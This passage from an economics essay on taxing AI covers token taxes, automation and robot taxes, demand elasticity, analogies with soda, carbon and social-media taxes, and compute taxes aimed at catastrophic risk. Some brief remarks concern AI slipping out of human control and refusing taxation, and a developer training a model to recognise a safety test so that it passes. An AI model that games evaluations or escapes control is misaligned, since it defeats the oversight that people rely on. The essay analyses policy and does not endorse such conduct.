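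Korinek and Lockwood's support for token taxes is narrow. As Albrecht points out in Economic Forces, a token tax that exempts business is a sales tax or VAT on consumer AI. Many services in the United States bear no sales tax, so a token tax on consumers there would single out AI, and Atkinson and Stiglitz's reasoning would count against it. Korinek and Lockwood expect different rates on different goods to become more useful as labour matters less, but for reasons that are not specific to AI, such as evasion and time use.

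They also set corrective taxes aside, noting in a footnote that the paper does not analyse taxes meant to steer innovation or to price the harms of AI, including existential risk. Their case against an early compute tax therefore applies only to using one to raise money. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* nevertheless cites them against people who want the tax to slow AI down. Both theorems are compatible with a tax that prices a real external harm.

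Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, who commented on a draft, thinks the paper focuses on the wrong problems. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) notes that most rich countries already tax consumption, and expects that fairly low rates would be enough if AI makes economies much larger. He thinks the loss of work is a bigger problem. He doubts that a universal basic income would be an adequate response, and instead suggests large wage subsidies, including for meaningful work that pays little today.

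Weinzierl is also more comfortable with taxing capital. Most countries tax dividends and corporate profits even though the theory recommends against it. He argues that the models omit a benefit of these taxes, since people are more willing to accept an economic system when its main winners pay. He is less sure that the second stage makes sense, because he doubts that AI systems that had slipped out of human control would let anyone tax them.

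### Reasons to tax business use anyway

The United States taxes labour more heavily than the equipment and software that might replace it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective tax on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They estimate that the effective tax on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from more generous rules on writing off investments. A firm that buys AI by the token owns little of this equipment and software, but it may benefit if developers pass on their tax savings.

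In their model, the best tax rates are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, the reverse of the current pattern. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4.02% and make a tax on automation unnecessary, as Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem implies. If Congress can't or won't change the main taxes, an automation tax of 10.15% would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15%.

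The reasoning depends on "so-so" automation, in which software does a task for only slightly less money than a worker. If a worker does a task for $100 and software does it for $95, society gains only $5 from the switch, and the worker may spend months looking for a job. The tax would prevent that switch but, by design, not one in which software does the task for $5. It also would not apply to work that machines clearly do better than people. A token tax applies in all of these cases.

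Critics dispute both the estimates and the remedy. ITIF (2020), responding to a related report from MIT, rejected its comparison of taxes on labour and machinery and argued that higher taxes on equipment would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation, discussing the example of supermarket self-checkouts, objected that the argument leaves out the productive work cashiers can do after they leave the till. That is a fair point about a single shop, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that displaced workers often don't find equally productive work, because high taxes and other labour-market problems keep employment too low.

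Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer a different argument, which would apply even if the tax code were neutral. Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces them keeps all the savings, but most of the lost spending falls on other firms. In their model the right tax on each automated task is:

tax = λ(1 − η)w × (1 − 1/N)

Here w is the wage for the task, η is the share of lost pay that workers recover from new jobs or benefits, λ is the share of income they spend on the industry's products, and N is the number of competing firms. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the industry, so spending falls by $35. With seven firms, the automating firm loses $5 of sales and its rivals together lose $30. The tax equals the rivals' loss of $30. With these values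 and the paper's illustrative cost of integrating AI, firms automate 65% of tasks without the tax and 35% with it.

A $30 tax on $30 worth of AI is a 100% rate. At the 3% starting rate in Casar's bill, the tax on the same purchase would be 90 cents. The gap widens as AI gets cheaper, because a percentage tax falls with the price of the AI, while the loss to other firms depends on the wage.

I would not rely heavily on the 100% figure, because it comes from illustrative numbers. The model's definition of efficiency is also open to question.

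Output in the basic version is fixed, so lower spending leads only to lower prices, and the benchmark is the amount of automation that maximises the firms' joint profits, which is also what a cartel would choose. That benchmark excludes customers' gains from lower prices, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, in an extension where AI also raises output, that their measure understates the gains to consumers. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such moves are unlikely, because workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

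Models of robot taxes start from inequality. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, a government wants to help people in routine jobs but can see only what they earn, not what they do. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, skilled workers can cut their hours and claim the same help. A robot tax avoids this problem by raising routine workers' wages relative to skilled workers' wages. The best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It then drops to zero, because the older workers who could not change occupation have retired and younger ones have had the chance to choose other occupations. The government would find it hard to keep to that schedule, since in every decade it would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then in routine work.

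Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, use the measured effects of industrial robots on American wages to calculate similar rates, from 3.78% to 6.42%. A 2018 version gave 1% to 3.7%. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* also shows that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot can do less to widen inequality. In *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), Werning calls people who favour a steep robot tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

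| Model | Reason for the tax | What it falls on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Tax code favours machines | Tasks that workers do nearly as cheaply | 10.15% |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Layoffs reduce rivals' sales | Each automated task | 30% of the wage in the example above |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Routine workers can't change occupation | Robots | 5.1%, falling to zero |
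| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen wage gaps | Robots | 3.78% to 6.42% |

None of these is a tax on tokens, and the robot models may not apply to AI. The case for taxing robots depends on robots holding down low wages relative to high ones. If language models mainly hold down the pay of programmers and lawyers, they narrow the wage gap, and the same reasoning could favour a subsidy. The case for a tax is stronger if they mainly replace junior staff and make senior staff more productive. Deciding which case applies requires evidence on how AI affects wages, which studies of factory robots cannot provide.

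### What the critics would do instead

ITIF does not think there is a large problem to solve. It estimates that at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, that share has fallen by about 0.1% a year. ITIF favours spending more on training and unemployment insurance. The revenue calculation is a good response to the claim that automation has already depleted tax revenue, but a weaker one to Korinek and Lockwood, who consider an economy unlike that of the past 73 years.

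The Reason Foundation also thinks it is too early to rewrite the tax code, and notes that AI often helps workers instead of replacing them. If the tax base does shrink, it considers taxes on final consumption more promising than taxes on computing. In Economic Forces, Albrecht suggests that computing might even deserve a subsidy, because other firms learn from what its producers and users discover. He doesn't insist on this, since he distrusts arguments from externalities on either side.

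Albrecht would rather correct the tax code's bias against labour, citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's observation that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. But he also opposes taxing capital, because he thinks investors can move their money elsewhere and leave workers with lower wages. To satisfy both views, a government would have to cut taxes on labour and replace the revenue, most likely with a consumption tax.

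A more direct remedy is to end tax breaks for machines. In its summary of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Brookings, the publisher, emphasises reducing bonus depreciation, which lets firms write off much of an investment immediately. South Korea similarly cut a tax credit for investment in automation, a change often described as the first robot tax. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the cut may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

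Not every tax break is a subsidy in the economist's sense, however. A sales tax that followed Diamond and Mirrlees would exempt every firm's equipment, so Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment favours data centres only to the extent that other businesses still pay tax on theirs.

Gordon and Patel want stronger taxes on capital income, and their argument rests on the federal budget. They cite work by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who estimate that AI could lower federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. Since the Congressional Budget Office projects debt of 175% of GDP by 2056, even the largest reduction would leave it near 126%, compared with 101% today. Debt falls furthest below the projection in the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy, even though the tax system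 collects only a fraction of those gains. If the government taxed them at ordinary rates, debt would end up below its current share of GDP. Gordon and Patel's options include higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and an end to the rule that cancels the tax on gains when an owner dies.

Taxing capital is a more convincing way to raise money than a token tax, but it may do nothing to save jobs. It can mean either taxing profits or slowing the write-offs for equipment, and only slower write-offs would affect employment directly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax on profits leaves the decision to automate unchanged. If replacing a worker adds $65 to profit, a 30% tax leaves the firm with $45.50, so it still replaces the worker. Slower write-offs can change that decision because they raise the cost of buying the machine.

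Korinek and Lockwood also object to taxes on capital income because such taxes discourage saving. They make an exception for rents, meaning returns above what investors needed to invest, much as Gordon and Patel do for windfall profits. But it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the return on a risky bet that paid off.

### The jobs are on the exempt side

Public-finance theory favours exempting business use from a token tax, but business use is where AI replaces workers. Under a consumer-only tax, a student would pay tax on a chatbot subscription, while a bank that replaced its call centre with AI would pay none. If Anthropic's sales are typical, the exemption would also cover most of the market.

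Production efficiency implies that the government should let the bank use the cheaper method, tax consumption or rents, and use the money to support the call-centre workers who lost their jobs. That is good advice if Congress passes the support, but otherwise the workers lose their jobs without compensation. Korinek and Lockwood discuss work by Korinek and Stiglitz, which finds that when redistribution is costly, a government may do better to discourage technologies that replace labour and encourage ones that make workers more productive. This approach stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless. A tax on business use could therefore make sense early, to protect workers, or very late, to raise money, but for a long period in between it would do neither well.

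Even early on, a token tax is a crude way to protect jobs, because it falls on every use of AI, while the economic models support taxing the replacement of workers. Casar's workforce-cost test for open-weight models comes closer to taxing replacement than the rest of his bill, but it would be hard to apply.

The rate of a tax matters as much as its design. In the example of a task that costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, a tax would have to exceed 233% of the AI's price before the worker became cheaper. A 3% tax would change the decision only where the two cost almost the same. It would also do little harm. The waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 3% tax causes about a hundredth as much as a 30% tax, provided it does not cascade. At the rates now before Congress, a tax on business use would save few jobs and do little damage to productivity, and the case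 for it depends mainly on what the government does with the money.

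## Would a tax change how people and firms use AI?

A 10% tax on AI would probably reduce use by a few percent in the short run, and some possible responses by buyers and sellers would not reduce any harm. Published estimates of how AI demand responds to price look larger, but most of them measure customers switching sellers, and a tax on every seller gives customers little reason to switch.

### How buyers and sellers could respond

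The maker of the contract-review tool can pay the tax and charge the lawyer more. If the lawyer keeps using the tool as before, the government collects some money and nothing else changes. If some lawyers go back to reading contracts themselves, data centres use less electricity and junior lawyers keep a little more work. But people will drop the uses that were barely worth their price, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. Nobody has measured how much of a token tax sellers would pass on, and Irwin and colleagues list this among the questions still to study.

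The maker could also switch to a cheaper model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes software that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to the best model. It gives representative prices of $30 per million tokens written for a top model and $1.20 for a small one. Switching to a small model would generally reduce electricity use, but the small model may miss more of the risky clauses.

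A 10% tax leaves the top model 25 times as expensive as the small one, so it adds little to the existing reason to switch to the small model. A fixed charge per token works against switching because it makes the top model cheaper relative to the small one. At Mark Cuban's maximum of 50 cents per million tokens, the prices for text that the models write rise from $30 and $1.20 to $30.50 and $1.70, and the ratio falls from 25 to 18. For text that the models read, the prices rise from $5 and 20 cents to $5.50 and 70 cents, and the ratio falls to less than 8.

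Irwin and colleagues worry that firms might run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid the tax. That could make some harms worse. A firm's own servers may use more electricity per answer than a large data centre does, and a developer can't spot fraud in requests it never receives.

Buyers can also economise on tokens by shortening their prompts or caching (storing) text that the model will need again. Their control is limited because the length of the answer depends on the model. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that polite prompts led to shorter answers, so adding "please" to a request could lower the bill. Developers can do much more. OpenAI reports that one set of engineering improvements cut the cost of serving a model by 20%.

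A per-token tax gives developers no extra reason to reduce the computing each token needs. In an example from Irwin and colleagues, a developer halves the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens, which would halve a compute tax but leave a token tax unchanged. They count this in favour of the token tax because the output is worth as much as before, but it is a drawback if the aim is to save electricity.

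Moving the computing elsewhere is the response most likely to defeat a tax on data centres. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may look for places with low taxes on electricity or water. A move would help residents near the original site but put the same pressure on bills near the new one, and emissions could rise if the new site's power is dirtier.

### How much demand responds to price

Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of all language-model use. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a negotiated contract.

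The cleanest estimate is from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so comparing hosts holds the model's quality constant. Using 32,539 daily observations, and allowing for lasting differences between hosts and changes in each model's popularity, Demirer and colleagues found that a host that raised its price by 1% sold 1.11% fewer tokens. Some of that drop occurs because OpenRouter's software picks a host partly on price when the customer has not chosen one.

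The effect of price is harder to estimate by comparing different models, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter use, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That difference is weak evidence of how much a given model's use would change if its price changed.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to correct for this with 27 weeks of data. Individual prices barely moved, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and followed each group's average price. The estimated elasticity was 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the whole market. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed individual versions of models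 for longer. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 from price differences between versions, and as much as 2 when they worked backwards from developers' profit margins.

A sale in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July OpenRouter offered OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna models at half price. Three days later OpenAI cut Terra's list price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026), so for most of the sale customers paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that use rose 5.6 times for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, which works out at elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. Use of Sol, a sister model that launched on the same day and stayed at full price, grew by only 11%.

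About three quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other developers. When the sale ended, both prices doubled overnight, as they would under a 100% tax, yet average use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. Both models were only a few weeks old, and their growth evidently outweighed the effect of the price rise.

| Source | What it compares | Elasticity | Fall in use if one seller's price rises 10% |
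|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Lisk | Groups of one developer's models | 0.78 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Versions of models | 0.7 to 2 | 6% to 17% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.11 | 10% |
| OpenRouter | Two models before and during a sale | 1.1 and 1.9 | 10% to 16% |

A tax on every seller would reduce total use by less than most of these figures suggest. Suppose one developer raises its price and loses 100 requests, 80 of them to rivals. If the rivals' prices rise too, most of those 80 requests would stay with the developer, and the market would lose little more than 20. Demirer and colleagues also expect the market-wide response to be substantially smaller than their estimate.

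The two demand models give a rough idea of how much smaller. In models of this kind, the market-wide elasticity equals the price coefficient times the share of demand outside the products in question. Lisk's coefficient is 0.211 and the assumed outside share is one half, which gives about 0.1. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are 0.69 and 19%, which also give about 0.1, or nearly 0.4 if the coefficient is 2. A 10% tax that sellers passed on in full would then reduce use by 1% to 4%. These numbers depend heavily on what each model treats as outside the market.

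Over several years the response could be larger, because firms take time to decide whether to build a product around AI. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while the number used grew by 450% (Fortune, 2026). If the price cut had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. The analysts also attribute the growth to better models and to AI agents that use more tokens per request, so the true elasticity is probably well below that. Growth of 450% a year would offset a 4% fall in use in about nine days.

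None of these studies covers consumer subscriptions. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays nothing extra for another question, so a tax on the subscription may lead some people to cancel but gives the rest no reason to ask fewer questions. People on free plans pay nothing, but if the law taxed the tokens they use, the company might set tighter limits or show more advertising.

The evidence is mixed on the common fear that token taxes would drive customers to exempt open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that most customers paid for closed models even though open models of similar measured ability cost about 90% less. A 10% tax is unlikely to make those customers switch. Lisk estimated that a 1% price rise for one closed product increased use of other closed products by 0.126% and of open ones by only 0.008%.

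But preferences can shift within months. Open models accounted for 25% of the tokens in Lisk's data, which end in February 2026. By July, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, accounted for 46% of the tokens that US businesses used on OpenRouter, according to a CNBC investigation cited by Forkast. The two figures cover different customers, but exempting open models looks riskier now than it did at the start of the year.

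### A 10% tax and a 71% price cut

The price of AI of a given quality has been falling so fast that the drop would soon offset a tax. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by 71% a year. This is because new models offer more for the money, while existing models mostly keep their prices. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $29 in a year without a tax, or $31.90 with a 10% tax passed on in full. The untaxed price would have reached $31.90 about 28 days earlier, so the tax in effect delays the price drop by about four weeks. A 3% tax, the starting rate on revenue in Greg Casar's bill, would delay it by about nine days.

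Many buyers don't get a price cut that large, because they keep moving to better models. The average price paid per token has fallen by only 17% a year. At the top of the market, list prices have risen. The investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5 when it launched in July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google had scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December.

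| What the customer buys | Yearly change in price | $100 of AI after a year | With a 10% tax | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same capability, from whichever model is cheapest | −71% | $29 | $31.90 | 28 days |
| The average token | −17% | $83 | $91.30 | 6 months |
| A flagship model whose price stays the same | 0% | $100 | $110 | Permanent |

In the first row, the tax always keeps use a little lower than it would otherwise have been. But use does not fall below today's level, so a government that expected it to would be disappointed.

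Falling prices also make a percentage tax less effective as a way to charge for harm. Suppose a request costs 20 cents and does two cents' worth of harm, so a 10% tax equals the harm. If the price falls to 5.8 cents a year later and the harm stays the same, the tax is about 0.6 cents, which covers less than a third of the harm.

### What other taxes have done

Since January 2017 Philadelphia has taxed sweetened drinks, including diet ones, at 1.5 cents per ounce. Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2021), in *The Impact of Soda Taxes*, found that shops passed on 97% of the tax, prices rose by 34% and sales in the city fell by 46%. Shoppers made up more than half of the lost sales by buying outside the city, so the net fall was 22%. Roberto and colleagues (2019), who studied chain shops, put the net fall at 38%.

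Seiler and colleagues estimate that the price elasticity of demand under Philadelphia's soda tax is about 2.1 for shops in the city and 0.85 when suburban sales are included. The OpenRouter estimates likewise overstate the effect of a tax on every seller. An AI tax that left out foreign sellers would also look effective in the domestic figures, because they would miss purchases that moved abroad.

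Britain designed its levy on soft drinks differently. When it began in April 2018, producers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on those with 5 to 8 grams, and 24 pence on those with more. A producer that cut the sugar in a drink from 9 grams to 4.9 therefore saved 24 pence a litre. The government announced the levy two years in advance, and many producers changed their recipes before it began. Scarborough and colleagues (2020) estimated that by February 2019, 15% of drinks were above the 5-gram threshold, compared with the 49% expected without the levy.

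Pell and colleagues (2021) found no change in the volume of soft drinks that British households bought a year after the levy began, but the drinks contained 10% less sugar. The Treasury had first expected to raise £520 million in the first year but collected about £240 million, as should happen when producers avoid a tax by removing the harm.

Philadelphia's drinks tax gave producers no reason to replace sugar with sweetener, because they would have owed just as much. Even if the tax had been designed differently, no global drinks company would have changed its recipes for one city. A single American state would have the same trouble influencing how developers build their models, whatever tax it chose.

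A carbon price charges directly for emissions, so a power company can pay less by changing fuel without selling less electricity. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found clear reductions in emissions in at least 17 of the schemes. The reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Where a carbon price already covers power stations, it also covers the electricity that AI uses, so a separate AI tax to reduce emissions would charge for the same emissions twice.

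Uganda's tax on social media shows the risks of taxing access. In July 2018 the government began charging 200 shillings a day, about 5 US cents, to use WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter and similar services. Many people avoided the tax by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide from the phone company which services a customer is using. In *Taxing Dissent*, Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2022) estimated that the tax caused a 13% drop in the number of Twitter users who shared their location, with larger effects among poorer people.

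Uganda's government expected 284 billion shillings in the first financial year and collected 49.5 billion, or 17%. That equals a year of daily payments from about 680,000 people, in a country of some 40 million. In 2021 Uganda replaced the charge with a tax on mobile data, which is harder to avoid because a VPN uses data too. People could likewise avoid a national tax on chatbots by using a foreign account or a downloaded model, so the tax would fall on those least able to do so.

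South Korea's so-called robot tax, which took effect in 2018, cut the country's automation tax credit by at most two percentage points. If a firm's credit fell from 3% to 1%, the after-credit price of a $1 million machine rose from $970,000 to $990,000, or about 2%. That increase is close to the starting rates in Casar's bill, so the research Faivre and Cen cite on Korean jobs offers some hope that small changes in price can matter. But a firm decides once whether to buy a factory machine, while it can change its use of AI from day to day.

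### Which harms can a tax measure?

Britain's sugar levy worked because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a drink, the sugar does the same harm whoever drinks it, and producers can take it out. Few harms from AI meet all three conditions.

Electricity comes closest. Utilities already meter it, and operators can reduce it with better chips, more efficient software or smaller models. A flat charge per kilowatt-hour, like Virginia's, rewards all of these. But it stays the same when the grid is short of power, when each kilowatt-hour raises neighbours' bills much more. For a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts, a charge of 88 cents per kilowatt-hour in only the 100 most strained hours of the year would raise as much as Andrea Salinas's 1 cent all year round, if the operator changed nothing. If the operator halved its use in those hours, perhaps by pausing training, it would save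 $4.4 million, compared with $50,000 under the 1-cent charge.

Uncertainty about demand is also costly, because utilities may build for data centres that end up using less power than planned. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on reserved capacity would encourage companies to reserve only what they need. Ohio has done something similar without a tax, by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

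A tax authority can't directly measure the job losses that AI causes. It can't tell a token that helps a nurse write up notes from one that replaces a typist, and a firm's layoffs have many causes. A government could tax layoffs directly, but firms might respond by hiring fewer people.

When the harm depends on what the user does with AI, a token tax can discourage good uses without preventing bad ones. Suppose a patient uses 1,000 tokens of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to understand a diagnosis, and a criminal uses the same number to write five scam messages. At $40 per million tokens, each pays 4 cents, and a 10% tax adds 0.4 cents. If the criminal sends 10,000 messages, the AI costs $80 and the tax is $8. One victim's loss of $1,000 would cover both many times over, so the tax will not stop the fraud. A clinic on a tight budget that uses AI to answer thousands of patients is more likely to cut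 back.

A closer copy of the British levy would base the rate on a model's performance in a safety test. A developer might pay nothing if its model refused at least 99% of requests for help with fraud, and 3% of revenue if it refused fewer. For a company with Anthropic's recent sales, the difference would be about $500 million a quarter, enough to change how it trains its models. But a developer could also pass by training its model to recognise the test, or to refuse anything that resembled fraud, including a bank's request for examples to show its staff. Unlike the sugar content of a drink, a model's refusal rate also depends on which requests the tester tries.

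## Can a tax on computing power reduce the risk of catastrophe?

A tax on computing power could slow the development of the most capable AI models. But the tax would probably have to be several times the price of the computing to reduce the risk of catastrophe by much. Economists who have modelled this risk mostly recommend limits or mandatory testing, sometimes alongside a tax.

### Private gains, shared risk

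The harms in the previous section are individually small but happen often. Some AI researchers also fear a single catastrophe, in which people lose control of an AI system or someone uses one to make a weapon that kills much of the population. Faivre and Cen regard this risk as an externality. The developer keeps the profit from a more powerful model, while everyone, including future generations, bears the risk. Developers therefore have reason to train larger models sooner than they would if they bore all the risk themselves.

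A corrective tax would charge AI developers for the risk they impose on others, but the right charge is extremely hard to work out. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of life at which a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. On that scale, a developer should be charged $1,000 per American, or about $340 billion, for a training run with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States. If the chance is one in ten million, the charge falls to $340 million. A $340 billion charge would stop any training run, while a leading developer could easily pay $340 million. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say which probability is closer to the truth.

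Faivre and Cen argue that when production itself causes irreversible harm, a tax should fall close to production. For AI, this would mean taxing training rather than tokens, because a tax on each use comes too late once a developer has released a dangerous model without safeguards.

### Taxing training by formula

None of the bills described earlier taxes training to make it safer. One of the few worked-out designs came from a hackathon that Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held on ways to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people. It would tax the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data used to train it:

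tax = (P × D × γ) − exemption, or zero if that is negative

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the size of the training data in bytes, and γ is a rate that varies with the type of data. A developer that further trains an existing model pays only for the additional data.

The proposal sets γ so that the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion, about 200 times what such a model cost to train. At the same rate and with no exemption, the tax on a model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would be 73 cents. The formula therefore separates large general models from small specialised ones very well, but a tax of 200 times the training cost is more like a ban than a price.

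A tax on parameters multiplied by data is effectively a compute tax, because that product roughly measures the computing power used in training. It fits current methods less well than older ones, because developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which can take a lot of computing power but little outside data.

Size alone is an imperfect guide to risk, because the first developer to reach a new level of capability probably adds more risk than the fifth, which only matches what others have already released. A government could instead tax only models above, say, 30% of the size of the largest one so far, and charge more the further a model exceeds that threshold.

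Others are interested mainly in the revenue. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Jones (2025) ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, should fund safety research. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, or around $300 billion in the United States. In *compute tax* (2026), Bayesian Investor defends a tax on GPUs as an emergency source of revenue if AI takes people's jobs, but accepts that it would have significant efficiency costs.

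### Why a limit can be safer than a price

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should put a price on a harmful activity and when it should limit the quantity. The two give the same result if the regulator knows what the activity is worth to the firm, but different results if it misjudges that value.

Suppose a developer buys computing power in blocks, each worth a little less to it than the one before. The regulator believes that block number x is worth $(100 − x) million more to the developer than it costs, and wants the developer to stop at 60 blocks. The regulator can forbid purchases beyond 60, or tax each block $40 million, which would make the sixty-first block unprofitable.

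But the developer expects to win a large market and values every block at $30 million more than the regulator assumed. It still stops at 60 blocks under the limit, but under the tax it buys 90 and pays $3.6 billion. The extra 30 blocks are worth $1.65 billion to it before tax.

If every block does $40 million of harm, the extra blocks do $1.2 billion of harm, and society is $450 million better off with the tax than with the limit. The tax lets the developer act on information the regulator doesn't have. But if the first 60 blocks are harmless and going any further does $5 billion of expected harm, society is $3.35 billion better off with the limit.

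Setting the tax too high is also costly. If the developer values each block at $30 million less than the regulator thinks, the tax makes it stop at 30 blocks. If the danger starts only after 60 blocks, the tax prevents $750 million of useful computing without making anyone safer.

Weitzman's result covers the cases between these extremes. Let b be how fast the value of a further block falls, h how fast the harm from a further block rises, and e the size of the regulator's error. When both change at a steady rate:

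advantage of the tax over the limit = e² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

In the first case, b is 1, h is 0 and e is 30, which gives the $450 million above. If each block instead did $4 million more harm than the last, h would be 4 and the limit would be better than the tax by $1.35 billion. A sudden threshold is the extreme case of rapidly rising harm.

This argument concerns a regulator who misjudges the developer. A regulator can also misjudge the harm, and a limit protects against that error no better than a tax. If the danger really starts at 50 blocks, a limit of 60 fails just as the tax does.

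A tax can also work like a limit. A one-off charge of $5 billion for going past 60 blocks would stop the developer, because all the computing it would want beyond that point is worth only $2.45 billion to it. A rate that rises steeply with scale works similarly. A government that sets a limit can still raise money by auctioning the right to train within it.

### How fast should AI spread?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop it. In the model, AI speeds up economic growth but may also cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer when they are already rich.

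For example, suppose AI makes income grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached. Let c be income relative to today's, and suppose the best plan maximizes well-being multiplied by the chance of survival.

| Well-being at income c | Best time to stop | Income by then | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
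| 6 + ln c, which has no upper limit | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c, which never exceeds 7 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Both rows start at 6 today. In the second row, even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so it can't justify much risk. People who agree about the dangers of AI may therefore still disagree about how much a tax should slow it. Jones's model can't show how companies would respond to a tax, because in it a single social planner decides whether to use AI (Markus' Academy, 2023).

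The model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) does include companies. Each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. If none has come after 20 years, that estimate falls to about 8%.

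The best path is to adopt the technology slowly, with full adoption taking about 40 years if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6% and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. The best delay is longer when the technology raises growth more, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and because a short wait sacrifices less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Companies adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage. A tax can correct this if it differs by sector:

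tax = chance that a disaster is coming × its yearly rate of arrival × chance of being unable to switch back × yearly damage the firm ignores ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With the example's numbers, a firm that ignores damage equal to its output should pay a tax of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or 36% of its output. Raising the assumed growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% increases this to 250%, which shows how sensitive the tax is to assumptions about the distant future.

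A compute tax would be the same for every sector, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt a new technology. If AI-made disinformation damages democracy but is profitable for social media companies, those companies may still adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. They find that combining this restriction with a uniform tax works better than either alone.

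The model assumes that society does not mind risk for its own sake, that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If early use taught people how to make AI safe, faster adoption could be better. The model also leaves out training runs, so it supports slowing the use of AI in risky sectors more directly than it supports taxing developers' computing.

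### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

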